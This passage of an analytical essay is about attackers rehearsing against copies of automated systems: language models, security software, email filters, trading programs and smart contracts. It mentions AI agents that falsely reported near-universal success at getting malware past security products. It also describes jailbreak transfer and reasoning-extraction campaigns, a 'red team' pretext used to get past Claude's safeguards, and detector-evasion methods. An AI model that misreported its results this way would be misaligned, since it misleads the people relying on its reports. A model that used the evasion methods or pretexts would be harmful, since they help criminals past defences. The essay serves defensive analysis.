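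All these models are now obsolete, but a later experiment supports the explanation. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, tested 33 attacks on 20 open-weight models. Attacks transferred more often between models that processed ordinary, harmless text in similar ways. Training one model on another's harmless answers increased transfer, although the training included no attacks. A company that distils a rival's model to copy its abilities may therefore unintentionally make the copy somewhat more useful for rehearsing attacks on the original.

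In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found much less transfer. They tested computed attacks, which are strings of characters tuned to one model, on 13 open models and saw poor and inconsistent results. Attacks that people write may transfer better, as the ring attack in Go did once a person had learned it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which people attacked 22 AI agents. Many of the successful attacks also worked on other models.

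Some opponents practise on the real system. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract its reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority, and the laboratory then used the few methods that had worked in a much larger campaign. Because this rehearsal took place on the deployed model, Anthropic could see and count the attempts, which it could not have done if the laboratory had used a private copy. It could also have changed the model before the main campaign began.

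Operators can also make the imitation worse. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise AI companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and Google says its defences can reduce a student model's performance. An opponent who trained on altered answers would practise against a model that differs from the real one in unknown ways. But the agencies report that Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. An operator who suspects the wrong customer also gives that customer worse answers.

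### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself and doesn't need to imitate it. The standard work on preventing this theft is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways of attacking a laboratory, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware, and divided attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation.

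| Class of attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2. Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals for several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4. Leading state cyber organisations, in a standard operation | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
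| 5. The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years | Up to $1 billion |

A laboratory reaches security level 3, for example, if it could probably stop a class 3 attacker. Nevo and colleagues thought that no laboratory could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would take years and require help from national security agencies.

A government preparing for war belongs to class 4 or 5, and the leading laboratories have mostly aimed lower. The stronger protections Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 were meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that single the company out. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, which used RAND's scale, recommended about level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks and about level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research.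 These are the companies' own targets and don't show that either company would withstand a real attempt.

A thief may be able to steal a model from a customer instead of from the laboratory that trained it. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The copy was compressed, so its answers may not always have matched the original's, but anyone could practise against it.

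Smaller military suppliers are probably easier targets than the leading laboratories. Anthropic describes a hacking operation, consistent with Russian state espionage, that stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. The hackers spent several days reverse-engineering it and worked out the system's design, components and suppliers. Anthropic does not mention a stolen model or any rehearsal against one. The hackers did all this without capturing a drone, so the encryption and tamper-resistant cases described in the previous section would not have stopped them.

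An opponent who steals a model's weights gets white-box access and can run as many private trials as they can pay for. The stolen copy lacks the filters, instructions and connections to other software that surround the fielded model, unless the opponent steals those too. It also becomes outdated when the fielded model is replaced. Commercial developers replace their models every few months, but an army that has to test and approve each version may keep an old one in service much longer.

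### Military systems built on public models

Armies in China and the United States have taken an interest in models that anyone can download. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, including some at institutes of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military use. They trained their model, ChatBIT, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to process intelligence and answer commanders' questions. Meta's terms prohibited military use. There was no sign that the army had put ChatBIT into service. In 2025 Reuters reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology and could carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour.

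Meta changed its policy in November 2024 to allow US national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama. That month the US company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that it had trained further on military doctrine and the law of war. Its intended uses included planning operations. A Chinese opponent who wanted to rehearse against Defense Llama could start by downloading Llama 3, and an American opponent could likewise download the open model underlying ChatBIT or the open DeepSeek model running on a vehicle.

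However, an opponent may download the wrong model. Moonshot forwarded to Claude a request from a Kimi user who Anthropic assessed was probably affiliated with the PLA. The user had asked Kimi to look for abnormal behaviour in footage of one individual from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. Moonshot has published the weights of several Kimi models, so an opponent might reasonably have practised on one of those and learned little about Claude. The user didn't know which model was answering either. An army can avoid this uncertainty by running the weights on its own computers, but the opponent can then identify and download the same model.

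### Private changes to a public model

An operator can reply that nobody deploys the public model unchanged. Operators may train it further on private data (fine-tuning), give it hidden instructions, connect it to tools and databases, and put filters around it. An attack that works on the downloaded model must still work after all of these changes.

Fine-tuning is probably the weakest of these protections, because it usually starts from the public weights and changes them only slightly. Deepfake detectors built from one pretrained model shared faults even after fine-tuning. Angell and colleagues' results also suggest this weakness, since two versions of one model will usually process ordinary text in similar ways. An opponent can sometimes recover the private part of the model too. Carlini and colleagues mention work from 2021 that extracted a secret last layer by querying a model whose earlier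 layers were public. That method assumes that the operator left the public layers unchanged.

Hidden instructions protect better against computed attacks than against plausible lies in documents. A computed attack can depend on the exact text around it, so an unknown paragraph of instructions may make it fail. A false report of where a unit is depends much less on that text. The opponent can also rehearse with hundreds of invented sets of instructions and keep only the attacks that work with nearly all of them. The real instructions stay secret only until someone leaks them or gets the model to repeat them.

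Tools and private data change the system more. A model that reads intelligence reports and can query a database behaves differently from the same model in a chat window, and the opponent may not know which reports it receives or how its answers are used. Like the memory in the commercial cars, these additions can make an attack fail even if it works on the model alone. But a system that reads more outside text also gives an opponent more places to put an attack. For example, an army that has its model summarise enemy radio traffic or social media posts lets the opponent write part of the input.

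Together, these changes can turn an exact copy of the base model into a fairly poor copy of the fielded system. To measure how poor, the operator can download the same public model, have a separate team develop attacks on it without seeing the private changes, and then try those attacks on the fielded version. The team should get many attempts with different stand-ins because, as with the deepfake detectors, testing with only one can make the system look much safer than it is.

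## Attackers who test malware against installed copies of security software

Security software has to run on the customer's computers, unlike a language model, which a company can keep on its own. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software puts a small program called an agent on each laptop and server. The agent watches incoming files and the behaviour of running programs, and it blocks or reports whatever looks malicious. Some of its decisions follow rules people wrote, and others come from models trained on harmful and harmless files. It also sends records to the vendor, whose servers and analysts look for patterns across many machines. Any customer can install the agent, so an attacker who poses as a customer or breaks into a customer's account can install it too and test malware (malicious software) against it until something gets through.

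*Defeating Machine Learning* (Klein, 2015) considers an attacker who owns copies of an antivirus program and a learned detector but cannot take either apart. The detector had been trained on 40,000 files and missed 3.8% of malicious ones in ordinary tests. Klein still concluded that the attacker had significant advantages. Even a low miss rate can be enough for someone who can produce thousands of versions of a file and use only those that get through.

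### The laboratory that Sophos found

By June 2026, at least one criminal group had built a laboratory for this kind of testing. *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, a report from the British security company Sophos, describes the group's several virtual machines, which are simulated computers that a user can wipe and restore within minutes. One ran Sophos's EDR agent, another ran the agent of the US company CrowdStrike, and a third had no EDR agent. A fourth ran the server for controlling infected computers. The group also tested malware against Microsoft's Defender.

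The machine without an agent was a control. A program that crashes as soon as it starts does nothing suspicious, so an attacker who looked only for alerts would count it as a success. If a program runs properly on the control machine and fails on the one with Sophos's agent, the agent probably stopped it.

The attacker also used several AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. One ran on Claude Opus 4.5, handled the core operations and set rules for the others. Another tested malware against the EDR products, while the rest wrote documentation, set up virtual machines and helped hide the operation. Their instructions were to read published security research, pick out techniques, reproduce them in the laboratory and report the results. The attacker described the project as a "red team" exercise, meaning an authorised practice attack. Sophos thinks this description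 was probably meant to get around Claude's safeguards, and links the work to known ransomware and data theft.

The laboratory produced nearly 80 software modules and tested more than 70 techniques. At first the AI agents reported that most attempts failed. After repeated revisions, they reported that almost every module got past the EDR products, but the output Sophos recovered did not clearly support this. Sophos's Rafe Pilling says in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* that the company cannot fully explain the discrepancy. Pilling thinks hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce, probably contributed.

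The near-universal success rate therefore does not measure how easily these products can be beaten. Sophos makes one of them and has an interest in doubting the result, but it does not claim that all the modules failed, and an attacker with 80 modules needs only a few that work.

The discrepancy was also a problem for the attacker. Wang and colleagues could count their adversary's wins because a game of Go has a definite result, whereas someone testing malware has to work out from logs whether the agent detected anything. An attacker who believes a false report will deploy a tool that the agent catches. This kind of rehearsal therefore needs good records and a human check as well as the copy.

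Sophos describes a structured engineering cycle in which people reviewed the results and directed each new round, while AI mainly coordinated tasks and sped up development and testing. The laboratory was much closer to an ordinary software team using AI tools than to the automated training against KataGo.

The laboratory was also an unusual find. Sophos's *Fake AI, real malware* reviews a year of the company's casework up to the end of June 2026 and counts 38 confirmed cases involving AI. In 35, attackers exploited AI products or brands, mostly with fake installers. In the other three, including the laboratory, attackers seem to have used AI as a tool, though the evidence in one is circumstantial. Humans stayed in control in all three. But the review covers only what Sophos's staff noticed, and an attacker who uses AI to rehearse on a disconnected machine would not appear in it.

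### Test copies that report to the vendor

Sophos discovered the laboratory because a test machine there was reporting to Sophos. An unfamiliar computer had registered under a customer's account, and the security agent on it raised alerts about malicious files in a test folder. Investigators followed those files to the attacker's tools and the instructions for the AI agents.

Attackers who rehearse on a connected copy generally risk being observed. An EDR agent is designed to record what happens on a machine and send it to the vendor, so if the copy is fully working, the vendor can see the attacker's tests, although the attacker may not realise it. An army that tests a captured drone indoors doesn't usually have this problem.

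An extortion group made a similar mistake with Cortex XDR, a security product from the US company Palo Alto Networks. *TA Phone Home* (Thomas, Cruz and Dinh, 2025) describes how the group bought access to a company's network and then installed old versions of the Cortex XDR agent on two of its own machines to test a tool for getting past security software. Both agents connected to the victim company's account, which gave Palo Alto's investigators some access to the group's machines.

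The investigators found copies of the tool, videos of it running against various products, a browsing history and a company expense form. They used these to identify, with moderate confidence, one of the people selling the tool on criminal forums. According to Palo Alto Networks' *TA Phone Home* (2024), the attempt to get past Cortex XDR had failed.

A vendor can find attackers who are rehearsing by comparing the reports it receives with its other records. Sophos' *Pacific Rim timeline* (2024) describes a long campaign against the company's firewalls, which control the traffic between a private network and the internet. The firewalls were not learned detectors, but the attackers rehearsed on them in the same way, repeatedly restoring test devices to an earlier state. After an attack on customers in April 2020, Sophos compared the reports from its firewalls with trial licence registrations.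 It found a device in Chengdu, China, on which someone had been experimenting with the attack since February.

Sophos then built hidden monitoring software, and on 27 July 2020 it installed the software on a group of devices that it was confident belonged to the attackers. It soon saw someone developing a previously unknown attack. Three days later it sent a fix to every vulnerable firewall. By then the attackers had used the new method against a law firm and an IT company, but watching the rehearsal still limited the damage.

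An attacker can avoid such surveillance by disconnecting the test machine from the internet, but the agent can then use only what is stored on that machine. It cannot send an unfamiliar file to the vendor's servers for closer analysis, and nobody at the vendor can compare its records with those from other customers. It also stops receiving new rules and models. The attacker can fetch updates before putting any malware on the machine, but the test still leaves out the vendor's servers and analysts.

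Tests on a disconnected copy will therefore tend to make malware look harder to detect than it is. None of these cases shows by how much, but it must depend on how much of the detection happens on the vendor's side. An attacker could do most of the work offline and connect only for a final test. That would reduce the time the vendor could observe the work, but it would also let the vendor see the finished tool just before the attack.

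### Cylance's detector and Proofpoint's scores

An attacker gives up much less by disconnecting if the important model is on the customer's machine, as it was with a Cylance antivirus product that researchers reverse-engineered. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains that the product's learned model measured about 7,000 features of a file and combined them into a score from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless).

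The product stored the model in encrypted form but had to carry the key, as a drone cut off from its operator would. The researchers wrote a small program that called the product's own scoring component, so they could score any file without decrypting the model. They then read the code and the model's data to see which features mattered, and found that a group of easily changed features could outweigh the rest.

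One simple alteration raised a hacking tool's score from −852 to +999. The same alteration worked on all ten leading malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The researchers had a complete copy of the security software and plenty of experience in reverse engineering, but described themselves as having no particular expertise in AI.

Cylance's own tests gave a lower success rate of 50%, according to a 2019 vulnerability note from the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that tracks software flaws. Either rate would be very useful to an attacker, since the alteration took almost no effort. The note adds that the researchers' method would probably reveal features that attackers could manipulate in other products that rely on machine learning.

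Handwritten rules on a customer's machine are exposed too. VPN Central's *Researchers decrypt Palo Alto Cortex XDR BIOC rules* (2026) reports that InfoGuard Labs decrypted the behaviour rules in an installed Cortex XDR agent and found a blind spot. InfoGuard Labs reported the fault to Palo Alto Networks in July 2025, and the vendor later fixed it.

An email filter can reveal a lot about its model even when customers have no access to the model itself. Proofpoint's filter wrote its scores into email headers, technical lines that most readers never see. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the official record of the flaw, anyone who collected these scores could train a copycat model and learn from it how to write emails that scored well. In 2019 researchers at Silent Break Security, whom PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* names, used the scores to train the stand-in model mentioned in the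 first section, much as a company distils a language model from its answers. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the stand-in helped them get past the live system.

The scores made imitation much easier than a plain record of which emails got through would have. Suppose two emails reach the inbox, one scoring just above the threshold and the other far above it. Someone who sees the scores can tell which wording was safer, not just that both emails arrived, and can train a model on thousands of such differences.

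### Private scanning services

Criminals who don't want to build a laboratory can pay someone else to test their malware. Public scanning sites do not suit them. VirusTotal, the best known, runs uploaded files through many antivirus products but also stores them, as heise online's *Operation Endgame* notes. Criminals who test malware there may therefore give it to defenders before using it.

Scan4you sold the same kind of test with a promise not to share the files. It operated from at least 2009 until 2016 and had thousands of users, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. One customer tested malware that later stole about 40 million card numbers from a US retailer, which said the theft led to about $292 million in expenses. Another connected the service directly to Citadel, a kit for building malware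 that infected more than 11 million computers. These figures don't measure how much less the customers would have stolen without the scans.

A US court sentenced Scan4you's operator, Ruslans Bondars, in 2018, but similar services continued to operate. On 27 May 2025, US, Dutch and Finnish authorities shut down AVCheck, one of the largest of these services, and related sites that disguised malware. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that criminals had used these sites for more than a decade, at prices from $15 to $1,000. The sites therefore probably overlapped with Scan4you and stayed in operation about nine years longer. The FBI linked one of them to the developers of the Ryuk ransomware and to at least 37 other investigations.

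Besides closing the sites, the police gathered evidence about the services and their users. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, US investigators made undercover purchases to confirm what the services were for. The Dutch police put up a fake login page to confront and warn users, and the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* reports that the investigation had produced key evidence about them. The police also seized a database of usernames, email addresses and payment details, according to TechNadu's *Operation Endgame*. A private scanner keeps test files away from antivirus companies, but its customers have to trust whoever runs it with their identities.

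It is too early to tell whether the 2025 operation reduced this kind of testing. A larger group can set up its own machines, and Sophos found such a laboratory a year later. With its own copies, the group can also run malware and see how the agent reacts to the malware's behavior, which a scan of the file alone would not reveal.

### How vendors can answer

Frequent updates shorten the time a rehearsed attack keeps working. Cylance learned of the alteration on 18 July 2019, the day the news became public, and three days later released a patch that installed automatically on connected products. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that the alteration still worked on the home edition, and it could not check Cylance's assurance that the business edition was safe. Learned detectors had appealed to customers partly because they could supposedly go for years without an update, but going without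 updates also gives attackers more time to use any fault they find.

A quick patch may leave similar faults in place. Cylance removed the features easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the published alteration and make new ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this view on what had happened to image-recognition models, and knew of no public evidence about whether files were harder to manipulate than images. Only a new attack on the patched product could have settled the question, as with KataGo's retrained networks.

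Updates also reach the attacker, as they did with KataGo and captured drones, because a connected test copy receives each new version at about the same time as customers do. Sophos knew that the attackers were reading its patch notices, so it hid its July 2020 fix among repairs for several unrelated minor faults. The attackers had tried from the start to stop infected firewalls from accepting fixes, which suggests that updates were hurting them.

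Frequent updates also carry risk, because a vendor that updates every few hours has less time to test each change, and its agents run deep inside the customer's system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

Checks that run on the vendor's servers are harder to rehearse against because no installed copy contains them. Sophos and Palo Alto Networks provide the best evidence that these checks work, since both caught attackers through the reports that test copies sent back. That evidence is biased in the vendors' favour, because the laboratories they missed go unreported. Proofpoint's scores show that the vendor must also keep the reasoning behind such a check private. Even a bare decision to block a file gives the attacker information. A server can instead record a suspicious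 file without reacting at once, but on a real customer's machine the delay might let the attack succeed.

The CERT Coordination Center recommends several independent layers of defense, such as a filter on the email server, monitoring of network traffic, and software on each computer. If two layers each missed 10% of attacks for unrelated reasons, only 1% would pass both. This calculation does not hold for an attacker who has copies of both layers and uses only the attacks that pass both. As with combined sensors, the layers mainly make rehearsal harder, because the attacker has to find out which products the victim uses and get a copy of each.

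Some groups already do part of this work. The ransomware group Black Basta tested against the products of at least four security companies before launching attacks, according to leaked material cited by Cyber Daily. Layers of security also protect only the machines that have them. In one case from Sophos's review, an attacker broke into a financial company through a device that Sophos was not monitoring, and the company's other machines flagged the custom malware as soon as it arrived.

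Vendors can also check who their customers are. Lawfare explains that they try not to sell to criminals, but an underground market helps attackers get around this. SecurityWeek describes attackers who rent access to security products, use stolen passwords and offer insiders more than $20,000. The Nitrogen group poses as real companies to obtain licences. SentinelOne's *Top Tier Target* (2025) adds that ransomware groups have been probing for ways into the company's own platform.

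Checks at the point of sale would probably have done little in either case where a test copy exposed the attackers. Sophos found the unfamiliar machine in a customer's account, and the extortionists had connected theirs to their victim's account. An alert whenever an unknown computer joins a customer's account would be more useful in such cases.

Easy access can also help a vendor. In 2025 an attacker came across an advertisement for the security company Huntress, started a trial and installed its agent on their work machine. The attacker may have wanted to study the product or just protect the computer. Huntress's analysts recognised the machine's name from earlier incidents and removed the agent 84 minutes after installation. By then they had collected a browsing history covering about three months of the attacker's work. Removing the agent sooner would have reduced both the attacker's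 time to study it and Huntress's time to watch the attacker.

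## Trading programs in Oslo and on Ethereum

When attackers' test machines report to a security vendor, the vendor can watch them practise, often without their knowing it. Traders who study a trading program on a stock exchange always practise in public, because every order reaches the real market and leaves a record. They can still learn a lot, because the program will trade with anyone. On the Ethereum blockchain, an opponent can often do better by downloading an exact copy of the program.

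### The price steps in Timber Hill's program

In 2007 Timber Hill, a subsidiary of the US broker Interactive Brokers, was running a market-making program on the Oslo stock exchange. All day the program offered to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and Timber Hill earned the difference. Some of the shares it traded had few other buyers or sellers.

Two Norwegian day traders who did not know each other, Peder Veiby and Svend Egil Larsen, found the same fault in Timber Hill's trading program. TradeWinds reports that Veiby was trading to pay for business school and Larsen for a living. A market maker normally raises its prices after a large purchase, because the purchase suggests that the shares are priced too low. According to Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment in the case, Timber Hill's program raised its prices after every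 purchase, however small, even if the buyer took only some of the shares on offer.

In an invented example, the program buys at 99 kroner, sells at 101, and moves both prices by 1 krone after each trade. A trader makes one large purchase, four small ones and one large sale:

| Trade | Price per share | Program then buys at | Program then sells at | Trader's total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 shares | 101 | 100 | 102 | 101,000 |
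| Buy 10 | 102 | 101 | 103 | 102,020 |
| Buy 10 | 103 | 102 | 104 | 103,050 |
| Buy 10 | 104 | 103 | 105 | 104,090 |
| Buy 10 | 105 | 104 | 106 | 105,140 |
| Sell all 1,040 | 104 | 103 | 105 | – |

The sale brings in 1,040 × 104 = 108,160 kroner, a profit of 3,020. Selling the first 1,000 shares straight back would have lost the trader 1,000 kroner, because the program was then paying 100 for shares it had just sold at 101. The trader buys the 40 extra shares only to raise the price at which the program will buy back the first 1,000.

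The real program did not always buy everything back at once, and it lowered its prices after each sale. If it bought 520 of the shares at 104 and the other 520 at 103, the profit would fall to 2,500 kroner. The two traders also used the method in reverse. They sold a large block first, pushed the price down with small sales, and then bought the shares back for less.

A program that moved its prices in proportion to the size of each trade would not have this fault. If 1,000 shares moved the price by 1 krone, 10 shares would move it by only 0.01, and the trader would lose about 1,039 kroner on the same series of trades. Timber Hill eventually stopped its program from changing prices after every trade regardless of volume.

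Veiby made 243,000 kroner before fees in 42 such episodes, and Larsen made 156,442 in 30. Each averaged between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner per episode, or roughly $1,000, though they sometimes lost money. The method worked only when few other people were trading the same shares. The traders also had to finish within a few minutes, before someone else's order could break the pattern.

Neither trader had a copy of the program. They noticed the pattern by watching orders and trades, guessed that a computer was responsible, and traded against it with real money. That was enough to exploit a fault this simple, because each small purchase risked little and the program reacted the same way every time.

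Practising on the real market exposed the traders. The exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms several times from December 2007, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange paused trading in one of the shares because its price was swinging so much. But the alarms went to the exchange, while only Timber Hill could change the program, and the charges against Veiby include trades up to 31 March.

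### The Norwegian convictions and acquittal

In October 2010 the Oslo District Court convicted both traders of market manipulation. It gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and confiscated 165,000 kroner from him. Larsen received a suspended sentence of 90 days and had 105,000 kroner confiscated. The court warned that if it allowed such trading, more people would do it, and the resulting price swings could frighten off investors.

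Prosecutors charged the traders with misleading the market as a whole, rather than Timber Hill. In *Robotsaken*, a presentation on the conviction, Kjøde (2010) concluded that it therefore made no difference whether a person or a machine had started the manipulation. An appeal court acquitted the traders a year later, and the prosecutors appealed to the Supreme Court.

On 2 May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two. All five judges agreed that the trades fitted the statute's definition of market manipulation in two ways. The small purchases gave a misleading signal about demand, because the traders made them to move the price, not to own more shares. They also brought the price to an artificial level. It did not matter that this lasted only minutes, because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2011, in a case about a price that lasted one second, that the law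 sets no minimum time.

The judges disagreed about whether the traders should be punished anyway. Norwegian criminal law has a general reservation that lets a court acquit people whose conduct fits the words of a statute but is not what the legislature meant to punish. Judge Webster, writing for the majority, pointed out that investors often do things that fit this statute's wording. For example, someone who wants many shares may place only small orders to keep the price from rising, which also gives a misleading signal about demand.

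The majority gave weight to expert witnesses and other market participants, who considered the traders' conduct generally accepted. The Supreme Court of Norway (2012) adds in its English summary that the traders had acted openly, given no false information and in effect "reacted to an inefficiency in the market". They were also small traders who could do little harm. They usually left some shares on offer at the lower price, so other investors had little reason to think the shares were too cheap.

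Webster also reasoned that a company may sensibly use an imperfect program and accept that a few people will profit from its predictable behavior, because a better program could cost more than the company loses to them. The majority was reluctant to make it a crime for other investors to adapt to such a program, although Webster admitted having doubts about the result.

Judge Tønder, dissenting, replied that a human trader who kept losing money in this way would soon stop. The program could not correct itself, so the two traders kept creating artificial prices for months. In Tønder's view, they should have told the financial regulator about the fault and asked whether they could keep using it. Tønder also said that a manager at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times, and that price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's derivatives.

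The disagreement is largely about who should pay for a fault in a program. The majority's position makes most sense if only the operator loses money, since the operator chose the program and can repair it. Tønder's evidence about the bank suggests that others may also have been affected, although nobody showed that anyone except Timber Hill lost money.

A month after the judgment, Knudsen (2012), the prosecutor in the case, asked in *Robotsaken* whether people were now free to manipulate a market as long as they traded against a robot. Knudsen listed points relevant to the question, including the majority's doubt, the two dissents and new EU rules, but did not answer it.

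The Market Abuse Regulation does not clearly say when someone may exploit another trader's program. An extract from it in *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, a decision by Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, covers orders that mislead the market or distort prices if they also disrupt a trading system or make genuine orders harder to identify. The extract applies to any method of trading, including trading by algorithm, so it clearly covers people who use a program to manipulate a market.

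Larsen, at least, kept trading. AmCham Norway's *Norwegian day traders cleared of wrongdoing* reproduces a Financial Times report in which he describes buying cheap shares after the bank UBS forgot to set a lower price limit on one of its programs. UBS asked him to reverse the trade, and he declined.

### Exact copies of a blockchain

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It stores account balances and programs called smart contracts, which can exchange cryptocurrencies or make loans without a person's involvement. Anyone can read the contracts' code, copy the ledger as it stood at a given moment, and test transactions on the copy, which programmers call a local fork.

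A fork contains the contract, the money it holds and the other contracts it deals with. An opponent can attack the contract on the fork, see exactly how much the attack would have earned, and start again from the same state. In the earlier cases, only KataGo's opponents had a copy this good. An army with a captured drone still has to simulate the terrain and the weather.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project that Anthropic supported, tested how well AI agents could use such copies. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, came out in December 2025 and contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum and two compatible blockchains. For each contract, an agent received the code and a fork, and had an hour to write a program that exploited a fault. Like the agents in the laboratory that Sophos found, it could test an attempt, revise it and try again. It succeeded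 if it finished with at least 0.1 units more of the blockchain's currency than it started with.

Ten AI models, with eight attempts each, together succeeded on 207 of the 405 contracts. Some of the attacks might have appeared in the models' training data, so Xiao and colleagues looked separately at the 34 contracts attacked after that data ended. Three models together succeeded on 19 of them and took $4.6 million in simulated money, 92% of it from two contracts.

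The researchers then ran two models on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. The models found two new flaws, together worth $3,694 to an attacker. In one contract, a function meant only to estimate a user's rewards also added tokens to the balance of whoever called it. Running the cheaper model, GPT-5, on all the contracts cost $3,476, which would have left an attacker with a profit of $218.

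These results are a baseline from late 2025. Over the previous year, the amount that the best models could take from recently attacked contracts had doubled roughly every 1.3 months, though this rate is uncertain because a few contracts make up most of the total. Much more capable models have come out since. An attacker using one would probably find flaws that the 2025 models missed, unless the developers had already used the same models to find them.

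Scanning is cheaper for a developer than for someone searching many contracts for flaws. The researchers spent an average of $1,738 for each flawed contract they found, because they also paid to scan thousands of others. A developer who scans only their own contract would pay about $1.22 at the same average rate. A scan that finds nothing does not prove that the contract is safe, but at that price a developer can afford to repeat it many times.

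It is best to scan a contract before deploying it, while the developer can still change it easily. Xiao and colleagues found no way to reach the developer of the second flawed contract. Four days after their agent found the flaw, a real attacker, who had discovered it independently, used it to take about $1,000.

Even an exact copy becomes outdated, because people keep trading on the real blockchain. The flaw in the rewards function was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it in October 2025, but it could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take.

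A fork leaves out more of a trading bot. It contains the bot's contracts on the blockchain, but the program that decides which trades to make usually runs on the owner's computers. An opponent has to work out how the program behaves from the public record of its trades, or offer it something and see how it reacts.

### The trap set by the Peraire-Bueno brothers

Many bots on Ethereum make money from other people's pending trades. When a bot sees a large order to buy a token, it can buy the token first, let the order push up the price and sell immediately afterwards. Traders call this a sandwich attack. Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the money that can be made by choosing and ordering transactions.

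In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, took about $25 million from trading bots. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that they did this by running an Ethereum validator. Validators are computers that take turns adding blocks of transactions to the ledger, one block about every 12 seconds.

The brothers offered the bots trades that looked worth sandwiching. The bots bought tokens ahead of these trades, expecting to sell them within the same block. Most validators use software called MEV-Boost to receive blocks that specialised firms build. An intermediary called a relay hides the contents of a block until the validator has committed to it, because a validator who saw the contents earlier could change the trades.

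A bug let the brothers see the contents of a block and still put a different one on the ledger. In their version, the bots' purchases went through but the profitable sales did not, which left the bots holding almost worthless tokens.

Prosecutors said the brothers had planned this for months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. The May 2024 indictment describes test transactions the brothers sent to learn what would attract the bots. These were trials on the live network, like the Norwegians' trades in Oslo. The relay software was public, so the brothers could also have practised with the bug on a private copy, but the prosecutors' claim of months of planning does not show that they did.

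The main charge was wire fraud, which in US law means a scheme to get money or property through false statements that matter to the recipient's decision. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that jurors deliberated for three days after a highly technical three-week trial but could not agree. Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. Prosecutors asked for a new trial as soon as February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025).

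On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted the brothers, finding no evidence at trial of a false statement that mattered. The brothers had sent the relay falsified data, but *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the false entries had no effect on what the relay did. The brothers profited from a bug in the relay.

Clarke also noted that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". She did not approve of what the brothers did, and left open whether it was moral or broke laws that prosecutors had not used. US prosecutors generally cannot appeal an acquittal that follows a hung jury, so the ruling will probably stand, but it does not bind other judges.

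### The bait for jaredfromsubway.eth

On 20 June 2026 somebody took about $7.5 million from jaredfromsubway.eth, one of the busiest sandwich bots on Ethereum. The security company Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey* attributes an estimated 70% of all sandwich attacks on the network to it. The bot had been trading since early 2023, and anyone could study its transactions on the public ledger.

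That record showed that the bot would put up large sums for tiny gains. The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) reports that in May the bot committed more than $1.14 million to get ahead of a trade worth a few dollars.

The attacker exploited the permissions that bots give when they trade. To make almost any trade on Ethereum, a bot has to allow a contract to take up to a set amount of a token from its account. The permission stays open until the contract uses it or the owner cancels it. Over several weeks, the attacker deployed 66 fake tokens that imitated two digital dollars and WETH, a tradeable form of Ethereum's own currency, and created markets where trading these tokens seemed to offer a small profit. To collect that profit, the bot had to give the attacker's contracts permission to take its real tokens.

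The attacker started with small amounts. In one early trade, the bot put in about 0.602 WETH and got back about 0.603, a real profit of roughly two dollars. The trades grew until the bot was giving permissions for about 92 WETH each, or about $160,000. Blockaid counted 423 permissions in 42 transactions. Just over a minute after the last of these trades, the attacker used the open permissions to withdraw the money in a single transaction.

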